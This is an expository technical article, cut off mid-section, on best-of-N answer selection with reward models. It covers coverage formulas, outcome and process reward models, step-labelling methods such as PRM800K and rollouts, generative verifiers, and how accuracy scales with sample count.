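# How best-of-N selection with a reward model scales with labelled data and sample count

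## Choosing the best of several sampled answers

A language model that answers the same question twice will often give two different answers, because it picks each word partly at random. Best-of-N selection uses this variation. One model, the *generator*, writes N answers to a question. A second model, the *reward model*, scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't require retraining the generator, but it takes more computation at answering time, because the generator writes N answers instead of one and the reward model has to score them all.

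Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one ranked highest by a "verifier", their word for a reward model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. With this selection step, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

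### One problem, four samples

One of their problems concerns a kennel with 3 German Shepherds, which eat 5 kg of food a day each, and 2 bulldogs, which eat 3 kg a day each. How much food does the kennel need in a week? The dogs eat 15 + 6 = 21 kg a day, so the answer is 147 kg. Suppose that a generator writes these four solutions:

| Sample | Working | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 7 = 35, 2 × 7 = 14, 35 + 14 | 49 | 0.08 |
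| 2 | 5 × 7 = 35, 3 × 7 = 21, 35 + 21 | 56 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3 × 5 = 15, 2 × 3 = 6, 21 × 7 | 147 | 0.86 |
| 4 | as sample 2, in other words | 56 | 0.27 |

OpenAI's models really did produce the first three lines of working; the fourth sample and all the scores are invented for the example. Best-of-4 returns sample 3, which is right. (If two answers tie for the top score, the usual rule is to pick between them at random.)

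*Majority voting* needs no reward model. It returns the most common final answer, which in this example is 56 and is wrong. It is still a serious competitor. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports that voting over 40 samples per question significantly improved accuracy on arithmetic problems for all four language models tested. Voting works when the generator produces the correct answer more often than any other, so it cannot select a correct answer that appears once among several samples that agree on a wrong one. A reward model can, provided that it scores the solutions well. If it had given sample 2 a score of 0.90, best-of-4 would also have returned 56, even though the correct solution was in the third row.

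### Coverage, and why selection falls short of it

The probability that a single sampled answer is correct goes by the name *pass@1*. Call it p for a given problem. One sample misses with probability 1 − p, and if the samples are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N. So the probability that at least one is correct is

$$\text{coverage} = \text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each sample independently has probability p = 0.1 of being correct, coverage, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct, is 65% at N = 10 and 99.5% at N = 50. Even with p = 0.01, it is 63% at N = 100. No method that picks among the samples can have accuracy above coverage because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the generator wrote every answer that best-of-N returns.

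The formula applies to a single problem but is easy to misapply to a whole test set. Two problems with p = 0.2 and p = 0 also have an average pass@1 of 0.1, but their average coverage cannot exceed 50%, however large N gets.

How much of the coverage does a real reward model collect? Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, split the question into a generating part and a selecting part. Let k be the number of correct answers among the N, and let A_N(k) be the probability that the selector then picks a correct one. The success probability of best-of-N is

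$$S_N = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}\, A_N(k).$$

A perfect selector has A_N(k) = 1 whenever k is at least 1, and the sum equals the coverage formula. A selector that picks at random has A_N(k) = k/N, and the sum equals p, so picking at random from fifty samples is no more likely to give a correct answer than drawing one sample. A useful reward model falls between these two cases.

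Let q be the probability that a correct answer outscores a wrong answer to the same problem. With N = 2, selection succeeds if both samples are correct, or if only one is correct and it outscores the other, so S_2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)q. For p = 0.1, coverage is 19%. A reward model with q = 0.8 gets 15.4%, and one with q = 0.5 gets 10%, no better than a single sample.

As N grows, the reward model has to rank a correct answer above more wrong ones. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.1, then N = 50 samples will contain about 5 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, and best-of-N succeeds only if one of the 5 gets the highest score. A reward model that scores typical answers accurately can still fail if it scores a single wrong answer far too highly. Such an answer is more likely to appear in a larger sample, and with some reward models accuracy eventually falls as N increases.

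Selection can fall far short of coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. The researchers selected answers by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement among these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The reward model was off-the-shelf, and although it ranked high on the reasoning section of a public leaderboard, one trained for this task might well have done better. But the generator had solved nearly every problem at least once, so almost all the remaining errors were in selection.

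### Proxy reward and gold reward

The reward model's score, called the *proxy reward*, stands in for the true quality of the answer, called the *gold reward*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the difference between the two on general instructions, where there is no answer key and human judgements are expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, in place of human raters, and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on labels it produced. They could then measure both rewards for as many answers as they liked and find the point where a higher proxy reward stopped meaning a higher gold reward. Going past that point is *over-optimisation*, which many papers call reward hacking.

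A gold reward is easier to obtain in mathematics, where it can be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. This is the main reason so much of the evidence on best-of-N comes from mathematics. The check is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a solution can reach the right number through wrong reasoning (a *false positive*). Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school-level problems that the answer key had marked correct. The reasoning was valid in 96 and faulty in 6. The other 3 answered the same problem, whose key was wrong.

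### Labelled data and its units

Someone running best-of-N can increase both N, the number of answers sampled per question, and the amount of labelled data used to train the reward model. Labels cost money once, before anyone asks a question, while sampling and scoring N answers takes computation for every question.

Labelled data is harder to count than N, the number of sampled answers, because researchers measure it in at least four units, with no fixed conversion between them.

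- **Problems.** Cobbe and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of training problems. The full set has about 7,500, and each supplies 100 sampled solutions, so the same data could equally pass for 750,000 labels. A program assigned those labels by comparing final answers with the key.
- **Solutions.** Each solution carries one label, right or wrong. Researchers can add solutions to old problems without adding any new problems, which is cheap but brings less variety.
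- **Steps.** Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to judge solutions line by line. Their training set, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or nearly 11 labels per solution and 6 solutions per problem.
- **Pairwise comparisons.** Each label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these and set aside a tenth for validation.

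Which reward model had more training data can depend on whether the data is measured in solutions, labels or hours of human work. In their largest experiment, Lightman and colleagues compared a reward model trained on PRM800K with one trained on whole-solution labels, and they describe the second training set as ten times larger. It has ten times as many solutions but roughly the same number of labels. PRM800K took more hours of human work, because a program produced nearly all the whole-solution labels.

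### GSM8K, MATH and MATH500

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released along with their verifiers, is one of two problem sets that supply most of the measurements. It contains 8,500 school word problems written by people, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes between 2 and 8 steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Workers solved every problem again, and Cobbe and colleagues fixed or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. In a second round on a smaller subset, 1.7% of the problems still produced disagreements, and they take this as the share with serious errors or ambiguities. Such errors can affect results at large N. Brown and colleagues found a wrong answer key for one of their 128 GSM8K problems, and it was the only one for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the key in 10,000 attempts.

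MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Every solution ends with a boxed final answer, which a program can compare with the key after standardizing the notation. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For a rough human comparison, a university student who disliked mathematics solved 8 of 20 sampled problems within an hour, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

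Most later work tests on MATH500, a set of 500 problems chosen uniformly at random from the original 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues created it while labelling PRM800K. As that project grew, they were collecting labels on many solutions to the same 7,500 training problems, and a reward model trained on such data might learn those particular problems instead of how to recognise errors. To widen the pool, they moved the other 4,500 test problems into the training set, bringing it to 12,000. They showed that the remaining 500 had a similar mix of subjects and difficulty levels to the full test set.

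Because of the move, anyone who trains a reward model on PRM800K has used most of the original test set for training and has to evaluate on the remaining 500 problems. With 500 problems, an accuracy near 78%, which the best reward model of Lightman and colleagues reached, has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Two selectors that choose among the same samples share much of that noise, so a comparison between them can be more precise than either accuracy alone, but a lead of one point on MATH500 is still weak evidence.

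### Saturation in 2026

Frontier models have since come close to the maximum score on both collections. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard based on the company's own sample of 500 MATH problems, put Gemini 3 Pro first in January 2026 with 96.40%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.20% and GPT 5 with 96.00%, gaps of one problem each. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. In August, Agarwal and Jain (2026) surveyed published results in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* and found no MATH-500 score for any of their four frontier models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They did find a score of 98.6% for the Indian model Sarvam-105B. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark with no diagnostic value left for frontier models.

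*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed. Saturation therefore depends on which models are compared. This matters for best-of-N experiments, which test the selector and let the experimenter choose the generator.

MATH500 is nearly useless for comparing selectors when the generator is a frontier model. A model that scores 96.4% on one attempt gets 18 of the 500 problems wrong, so a perfect selector could gain only 3.6 points, and some of those 18 problems may have faulty answer keys. A weaker generator leaves more room for improvement. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scores 44.4% on the Vals AI sample. Yano and colleagues (October 2026) test recent reward models on MATH and GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-12B, an even weaker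 open model, and find wide gaps between best-of-N and coverage. However, a high score on these sets cannot show whether the selectors would rank the same way on the mistakes of a much stronger generator.

Another difficulty is that the problems and their answers have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on them. Using a weak generator does not remove this difficulty. Lightman and colleagues argued that any such contamination should affect all methods about equally and leave the comparisons between them mostly intact. That is reasonable for their own two reward models, which started from the same base model, but less safe when a new reward model scores an old generator's solutions. If the new reward model's base has memorised the answers, the reward model can identify correct solutions by their last line, and it will then beat majority voting by a larger margin than it would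 on new problems.

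## Training a reward model from answer labels and step labels

The kennel example used invented scores, but a real reward model learns to score from labelled solutions. The two main kinds are the *outcome reward model* (ORM), which learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer is right, and the *process reward model* (PRM), which learns from labels on the individual steps.

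### Answer labels

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers, which are ORMs, in three stages. They first trained the generator on the GSM8K training problems for only two passes. More passes kept raising its accuracy on a single attempt, but coverage at 100 samples peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because an overconfident generator produces less varied solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and the answer-checking program labelled each solution 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Finally, they trained the verifier on these solutions for one pass.

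The verifier starts as a copy of the generator. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token it computes a number for every entry in its vocabulary. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one entry for the verifier's score and added two parameters that rescale its number. Training pulls this number towards the solution's label after every token, including the early ones. If a solution s to problem x has T tokens and label y, and f is the verifier's output after the first t tokens, the loss is

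$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(x, s_{\le t}) - y\bigr)^2 .$$

At test time only the score after the last token counts. (Cross-entropy, now the more usual loss for ORMs, made a negligible difference.)

It may seem odd to ask for a score after the first few words. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, worked out what such a score means. Suppose that ten sampled solutions open with the same line and three of them reach the right answer. A score of v after that line contributes 3(v − 1)² + 7v² to the loss, which is smallest at v = 0.3. More generally, the score that minimises the loss is

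$$f(x, s_{\le t}) = P(\text{the final answer will be correct} \mid x, s_{\le t}).$$

The early scores are therefore forecasts of whether the answer will be correct, called *values* in reinforcement learning. The score after the last token estimates whether the finished answer is correct.

Cobbe and colleagues compared this token-level verifier with one that makes a single prediction at the end of the solution. The single-prediction verifier learned faster at first but soon overfitted, while the token-level verifier ended up more accurate and was still improving late in training. They hypothesise that the single-prediction verifier overfitted by memorising answers. Every training problem has one right answer, so a verifier trained on 100 solutions to the kennel problem can learn that 147 is the right answer without learning anything about the reasoning. Memorising the answer doesn't help a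 verifier score the tokens that come before it.

No experiment in the paper tested this explanation directly, but one result fits it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, makes memorisation harder. With 20% dropout, the single-prediction verifier was about as accurate as the token-level one. So token-level training seems to help mostly by reducing overfitting, and other ways of reducing it can achieve much the same.

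### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution to the kennel problem could multiply the 3 German Shepherds by 7 days to get 21, then multiply by 7 again and also arrive at 147. The program would give this solution a label of 1, which is a false positive, and training the ORM on it would push up the score of every token in the solution.

On easy problems they are a modest nuisance: Brown and colleagues found 6 among the 105 solutions that they read. On hard problems the share can be much larger. Let v be the probability that a sampled solution is valid, and f the probability that an invalid one hits the right answer anyway. Among the solutions with a label of 1, the share of false positives is

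$$\frac{(1-v)f}{v + (1-v)f}.$$

With f = 0.02, this share of the positive labels is 2% for a problem with v = 0.5 and 50% for one with v = 0.02. These values are invented, but the share rises with difficulty unless f falls about as steeply as v.

Lightman and colleagues trained two series of small ORMs on identical solutions. One series used labels from checking final answers, and the other used labels from a large PRM that accepted a solution only if every step passed. The second series selected noticeably better answers. They attribute this to its handling of false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. They add that false positives may be a bigger problem in MATH than in other domains.

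An ORM does not necessarily reproduce every error in its labels. The largest verifier trained by Cobbe and colleagues gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a faulty explanation. This is one of five hand-picked examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Step labels

One of the problems that Lightman and colleagues gave to their labellers concerns a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The numerator is 14. Suppose that a solution goes wrong in its fifth line:

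| Step | Text | ORM target | PRM target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | x / (3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | x = 7 | 0 | none |

The ORM gets a target of 0 for all six lines, although four of them are correct. It can learn where the error is only by comparing many solutions, whereas the PRM gets the location directly from the step labels.

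Step 6 has no PRM target because Lightman and colleagues supervise only up to the first error, to make the comparison with outcome labels fair. Under this rule, both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the position of the first mistake in an incorrect one. The rule also keeps human labelling effort similar, since a person without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway before calling a solution wrong.

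The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the paper defines neutral in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. The appendix on labelling instructions uses it for steps that are correct, reasonable and easy to verify but do not advance the solution. Counting neutral steps as correct is natural under the appendix's definition but more debatable under the main text's.

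The PRM can be trained like an ordinary language model. After the last token of each step, it predicts the step's label as if it were the next word, so a single pass over a finished solution scores every step.

### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. Because labelling stops at the first error, every labelled step follows steps that the labeller accepted, so the PRM learns the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. By the chain rule of probability,

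$$P(\text{all steps correct}) = \prod_{t} P(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ correct}),$$

and this holds without any assumption that the steps are independent. The main alternative is to take the minimum, which scores a solution by its weakest step. The two rules can disagree:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
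| B | fifteen steps of 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

The product selects A and the minimum selects B. Solution B has no weak step, but its fifteen 5% risks of error compound. With eleven steps or fewer, B would have won under both rules. If the scores are accurate probabilities, A is the safer choice. But if the PRM gives 0.95 to routine steps that are correct 99% of the time, replacing each 0.95 with 0.99 gives B a product of 0.86 against 0.59 for A, and both rules select B. The product therefore penalizes long solutions for small calibration errors, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against such solutions.

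They tried both rules with both treatments of neutral steps, selecting from 1,860 samples per problem on MATH500:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The scores differ by at most 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, which is too little to show which rule is best. Lightman and colleagues used the product, counting neutral as positive, for their other results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) score solutions by the minimum in *Math-Shepherd*, though they say they are following Lightman and colleagues.

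### How people labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. They removed labels used for quality control and labels from tasks that labellers could not complete, which left a training set of about 800,000 labels.

The labelling had two phases. In phase 1, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point in a solution. If every alternative was wrong, they could write a step themselves. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step. This process was cumbersome because many of the alternatives were repetitive and some solutions contained long runs of reasonable remarks that made no progress. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

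In phase 2, labellers judged complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This phase had ten generations. In each one, the generator wrote new solutions and the best PRM so far ranked them. Labellers then received mostly the highest-ranked solutions with a wrong final answer, because the researchers expected the PRM to learn more from convincing mistakes than from obvious ones. The researchers retrained the PRM on all the latest data between generations.

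This selection made the dataset very unlike a random sample from the generator:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Most of the solutions are wrong, but most of the steps are correct, because a wrong solution often begins with several sound steps. A PRM can learn from both the correct and the incorrect steps. If an ORM were trained on the same solutions, about six in seven would be labelled 0, so Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on a separate, uniformly sampled set.

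Before phase 2, each labeller had to judge 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. Each generation also contained 10 to 20 quality-control problems, and the researchers removed labellers whose work fell too far below standard. Labellers could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one particular route. The 75% pass mark suggests a fair amount of disagreement in the labels.

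### Step labels from rollouts

Wang and colleagues replaced the labellers with the answer key and a lot of computation. To label a step, a model called the *completer* continues the solution from that step k times, and a program checks the final answers. Each continuation is a *rollout*. If c of the k rollouts reach the right answer, there are two ways to set the label:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{k}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0. \end{cases}$$

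They used k = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter completer. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their verifiers on hard labels, mainly for convenience, and dropped the neutral class after finding it made little difference.

Nobody has to read the steps, but labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a variant, OmegaPRM, that saves computation by using binary search to find the first wrong step. If some rollouts from the middle of the solution succeed, the search moves to the second half. Otherwise, it moves to the first half. A sixteen-step solution then needs about four checks.

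The trouble is that a rollout label measures the chance of a correct ending, and a step can be wrong and still leave a good chance. In the fraction problem, a completer that rechecks the line 5x = 6x − 7 will notice the slip, restore the 14 and finish correctly. Conversely, a completer may fail after a perfectly good step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. Let r be the probability that a single rollout succeeds. The hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k:

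| Step | r | Hard label is 1 (k = 8) | Hard label is 1 (k = 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, easy problem | 0.20 | 83% | nearly 100% |
| Correct step, hard problem | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |

With eight rollouts, the wrong step usually gets a hard label of 1 and the correct step usually gets 0. Soft labels also score the wrong step higher, averaging 0.20 against 0.05 for the correct step. More rollouts do not solve the problem. Hard labels tend towards 1 for every step from which recovery is possible, while soft labels become very precise estimates of r, which does not measure whether a step is correct. A token-level ORM learns the same quantity from answer labels alone, but for the generator instead of the completer.

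*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. Rollout labels do depend on that model, called the completer, and a stronger completer can make them worse. When *Athena* (2025) tried a reasoning model as the completer, more than 98% of the steps were labelled correct, because the model recovered from most of the wrong ones.

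In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this harms the trained PRM by comparing four training sets. They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one. The last two columns show these accuracies for Omni-MATH, the hardest of ProcessBench's four problem sets for these PRMs.

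| Source of step labels | Training samples | Average F1 | First error found | Correct solution passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

Human labels gave the best F1 with the least data. The PRM trained on the new rollouts reported errors in nearly half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, against 9% of the correct solutions to GSM8K problems. That is roughly what one would expect if good steps on hard problems often carry a label of 0. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data failed in the opposite way and passed almost everything, so the noise does not push every model in the same direction. (When the four PRMs select the best of 8 answers, they finish within 1.6 points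 of each other and in a different order.)

After the last step of a solution there is nothing left to continue, so that step's rollout label is simply the answer label. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues also found that, in existing PRMs, a significant proportion of the lowest step scores fall on the step that states the final answer. Using the lowest step score from such a PRM as the solution's score often amounts to scoring the answer.

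Several groups have tried to clean the labels. Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agree on where the error is. This keeps about 40% of the data and gives results comparable to training on all of the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before the filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses the PRM's own confidence to correct the initial labels during training, and reports gains of up to 27 points in average F1 over training on the uncorrected labels.

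### Verifiers that write out a check

The reward models described so far read a solution and output numbers. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, have the verifier generate text instead. In the simplest version, the prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. This performs about as well as an ordinary ORM, or slightly better. The larger improvement comes from a version that first writes a step-by-step check of the solution and then gives its verdict. Since a written check can itself contain mistakes, the verifier writes K of them, v₁ to v_K, and averages:

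$$r(x, s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, s, v_i), \qquad K = 32 \text{ by default}.$$

In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to one streaming service for $10 and two others that cost $10 each, less 20% for taking both. The sampled solution prices the pair at $8 instead of $16 and concludes that he saves $42, when the right answer is $34. An ordinary ORM gave this solution a score of 0.999. The written check calculated the price of the pair and found the discrepancy, and the average score was 0.0015.

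This verifier uses more computation than an ordinary ORM. To score 16 candidates, an ORM needs 16 passes, whereas this verifier has to write 512 checks. At a fixed budget, some of that computation could have gone into generating more samples.

The verifier also needs examples of good checks to learn from, and for GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them. The researchers showed Gemini a reference solution with the correct answer while it wrote, then kept only the checks whose verdict matched the answer label. Filtering alone would keep about half of the worthless checks, because a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck. The trained verifier never sees a reference solution.

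*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) applies the idea to step labels. Its verifier, ThinkPRM, starts from a model already trained to reason at length and learns from 1,000 synthetic checks containing about 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench it scored up to 8 points higher than PRMs that output only a number and were trained on roughly 100 times as many labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the 8,000 labels, because the base model already had considerable checking ability.

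### Step signals from answer labels

Some methods use neither step labels nor rollouts. One example, cited in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), is PRIME, which derives an implicit reward for each step from answer labels. Such derived rewards have been poor at locating errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues retrained two earlier methods of this type on 197,000 labelled solutions and measured F1 scores of 41.5 and 45.3 on ProcessBench.

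TIPS combines answer labels with a written check. The model reads a solution, writes its reasoning, labels every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards only this final prediction, with 1 if it matches the answer label and 0 otherwise. The step labels also improve, because a model that finds the real error is more likely to judge the whole solution correctly. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2.

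The paper supports this with an inequality. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, R the model's internal state before it writes, and P_e its error rate on outcomes. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning carries about the steps. It must be large if the outcome is hard to guess before the model writes its reasoning (the first term on the right), the final predictions are accurate (the second), and the step labels almost determine the outcome (the third). If the model can guess the outcome without writing the reasoning, the first term is close to zero and the inequality doesn't guarantee that the left side is large. Even when the left side is large, this guarantees only that the reasoning contains the information, and the printed step labels could still be wrong.

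The experiments fit this account. Training improved F1 by 13.9 points with the written reasoning and by 0.7 points without it. One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its F1 peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues interpret this as the model taking a shortcut. So 3,200 labels are enough when the model can already check mathematics reasonably well, and the training makes its checking more reliable.

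Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, mix the two kinds of label. Their PRM tracks the probability p_t that the reasoning is free of unresolved errors after step t. For each step it predicts a *break* probability α_t, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a *repair* probability β_t, that it fixes an earlier one:

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

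Suppose p is 0.95 after the fourth line of the fraction solution, and the faulty fifth line has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0. Then p falls to 0.095. If the next line corrects the 7 to 14, with a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, p rises to 0.81. If every repair probability is zero, the formula reduces to a product of step scores, and p can never rise after a mistake. Allowing repair suits reasoning models, which often correct themselves midway.

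Step labels train p_t at the steps that have them, and the answer label trains the final value, which is also the solution's score in best-of-N. Since the final value depends on every earlier α and β, an answer label adjusts them all. When Gan and colleagues blocked this adjustment of earlier steps, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on ProcessBench and 0.5 points in best-of-N. Removing the step labels lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on ProcessBench but only 0.2 points in best-of-N.

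## How accuracy changes with the number of samples

Coverage can only rise as N grows, but best-of-N accuracy can rise, level off or fall, depending on how the reward model scores correct and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues start from the fact that selection succeeds exactly when the highest-scored correct answer scores higher than the highest-scored wrong one. The effect of N on accuracy therefore depends on how fast these two top scores grow.

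### A contest between two top scores

Take a problem with p = 0.1 and draw N = 100 samples. About Np = 10 of them will be correct, give or take 3, and about 90 will be wrong. That is the generation part. In the selection part, the best score among the 10 competes with the best score among the 90. Call these top scores M_c and M_w. The exact success probability is a sum over every possible number of correct answers, but for large N the count stays close to Np in relative terms, and the sum is close to its value at that typical count:

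$$S_N \approx A_N(Np) = P(M_c > M_w).$$

This holds as long as selection accuracy does not change sharply when the number of correct answers differs slightly from Np. In simulations by Yano and colleagues, the two sides were close.

With very few samples, the reward model's typical behaviour decides the contest. Let q again be the probability that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. The change from one sample to two is

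$$S_2 - S_1 = p(1-p)(2q-1),$$

so the second sample helps whenever q is above one half. If the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, this means that correct answers have the higher average score.

At N = 10,000, the average scores of correct and wrong answers matter much less. There are about 1,000 correct answers and 9,000 wrong ones, but only the highest-scoring answer in each group affects the result. Only about one wrong answer in 9,000 scores as high as the top wrong answer, so the result depends on the upper tail of the score distribution.

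Summary statistics such as AUROC need careful interpretation when the number of samples is large. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a verifier's scores on 105,840 samples. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is a version of q pooled over problems. The paper describes the scores of wrong answers as randomly diffused instead of systematically high, and concludes that the score is a stable signal for selection. That conclusion is fair for a handful of samples, but with thousands, a wide scatter among wrong answers is a concern because a few of them may get the highest scores.

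### Four patterns

The change in accuracy from N = 1 to N = 2 depends on q, and the limit at large N depends on the tails of the score distributions, so there are four combinations. The last column of the table gives the conditions for Gaussian (bell-curve) scores. There, μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation (spread), and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong.

| Pattern | From 1 to 2 samples | Limit for very large N | Gaussian scores |
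|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Better | 100% | μ_c > μ_w and σ_c ≥ σ_w |
| Delayed rise | Worse | 100% | μ_c < μ_w and σ_c > σ_w |
| Rise, then fall | Better | 0% | μ_c > μ_w and σ_c < σ_w |
| Steady fall | Worse | 0% | μ_c < μ_w and σ_c ≤ σ_w |

The larger spread always wins in the end because of how maxima grow. The highest of m draws from a Gaussian is roughly

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log m},$$

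where log is the natural logarithm. The mean adds a fixed amount, while the spread is multiplied by a factor that keeps growing, from about 3.0 at m = 100 to 4.3 at m = 10,000. If wrong answers have the larger spread, their top score eventually overtakes that of the correct answers, however far behind their average is. It may take an absurd number of samples, though.

The argument also applies to scores that aren't Gaussian. Extreme value theory shows that the distribution of the maximum of many draws from almost any continuous distribution approaches one of three shapes, depending on whether the upper tail falls off exponentially or faster, falls off more slowly, or stops at a fixed upper limit. The reward model can output either a probability or an unbounded number, because best-of-N uses only the ranking, and any rescaling that keeps the order gives the same choice. One can therefore apply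 the Gaussian formulas on whichever scale makes the scores look most Gaussian.

Yano and colleagues also describe a critical case in which accuracy settles between 0% and 100%. If scores are Gaussian, this happens only if correct and wrong answers have identical score distributions, which is rarely true. The critical case arises much more easily with a grader that gives many answers the same top score.

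These limits apply to each problem separately. A benchmark curve averages over hundreds of problems, so it can stay flat or even rise while best-of-N gets steadily worse on a sizeable share of them.

### Where the fall begins

In the rise-then-fall pattern, the wrong answers start with a lower mean and catch up because of their larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate the turnover by setting the two approximate maxima equal:

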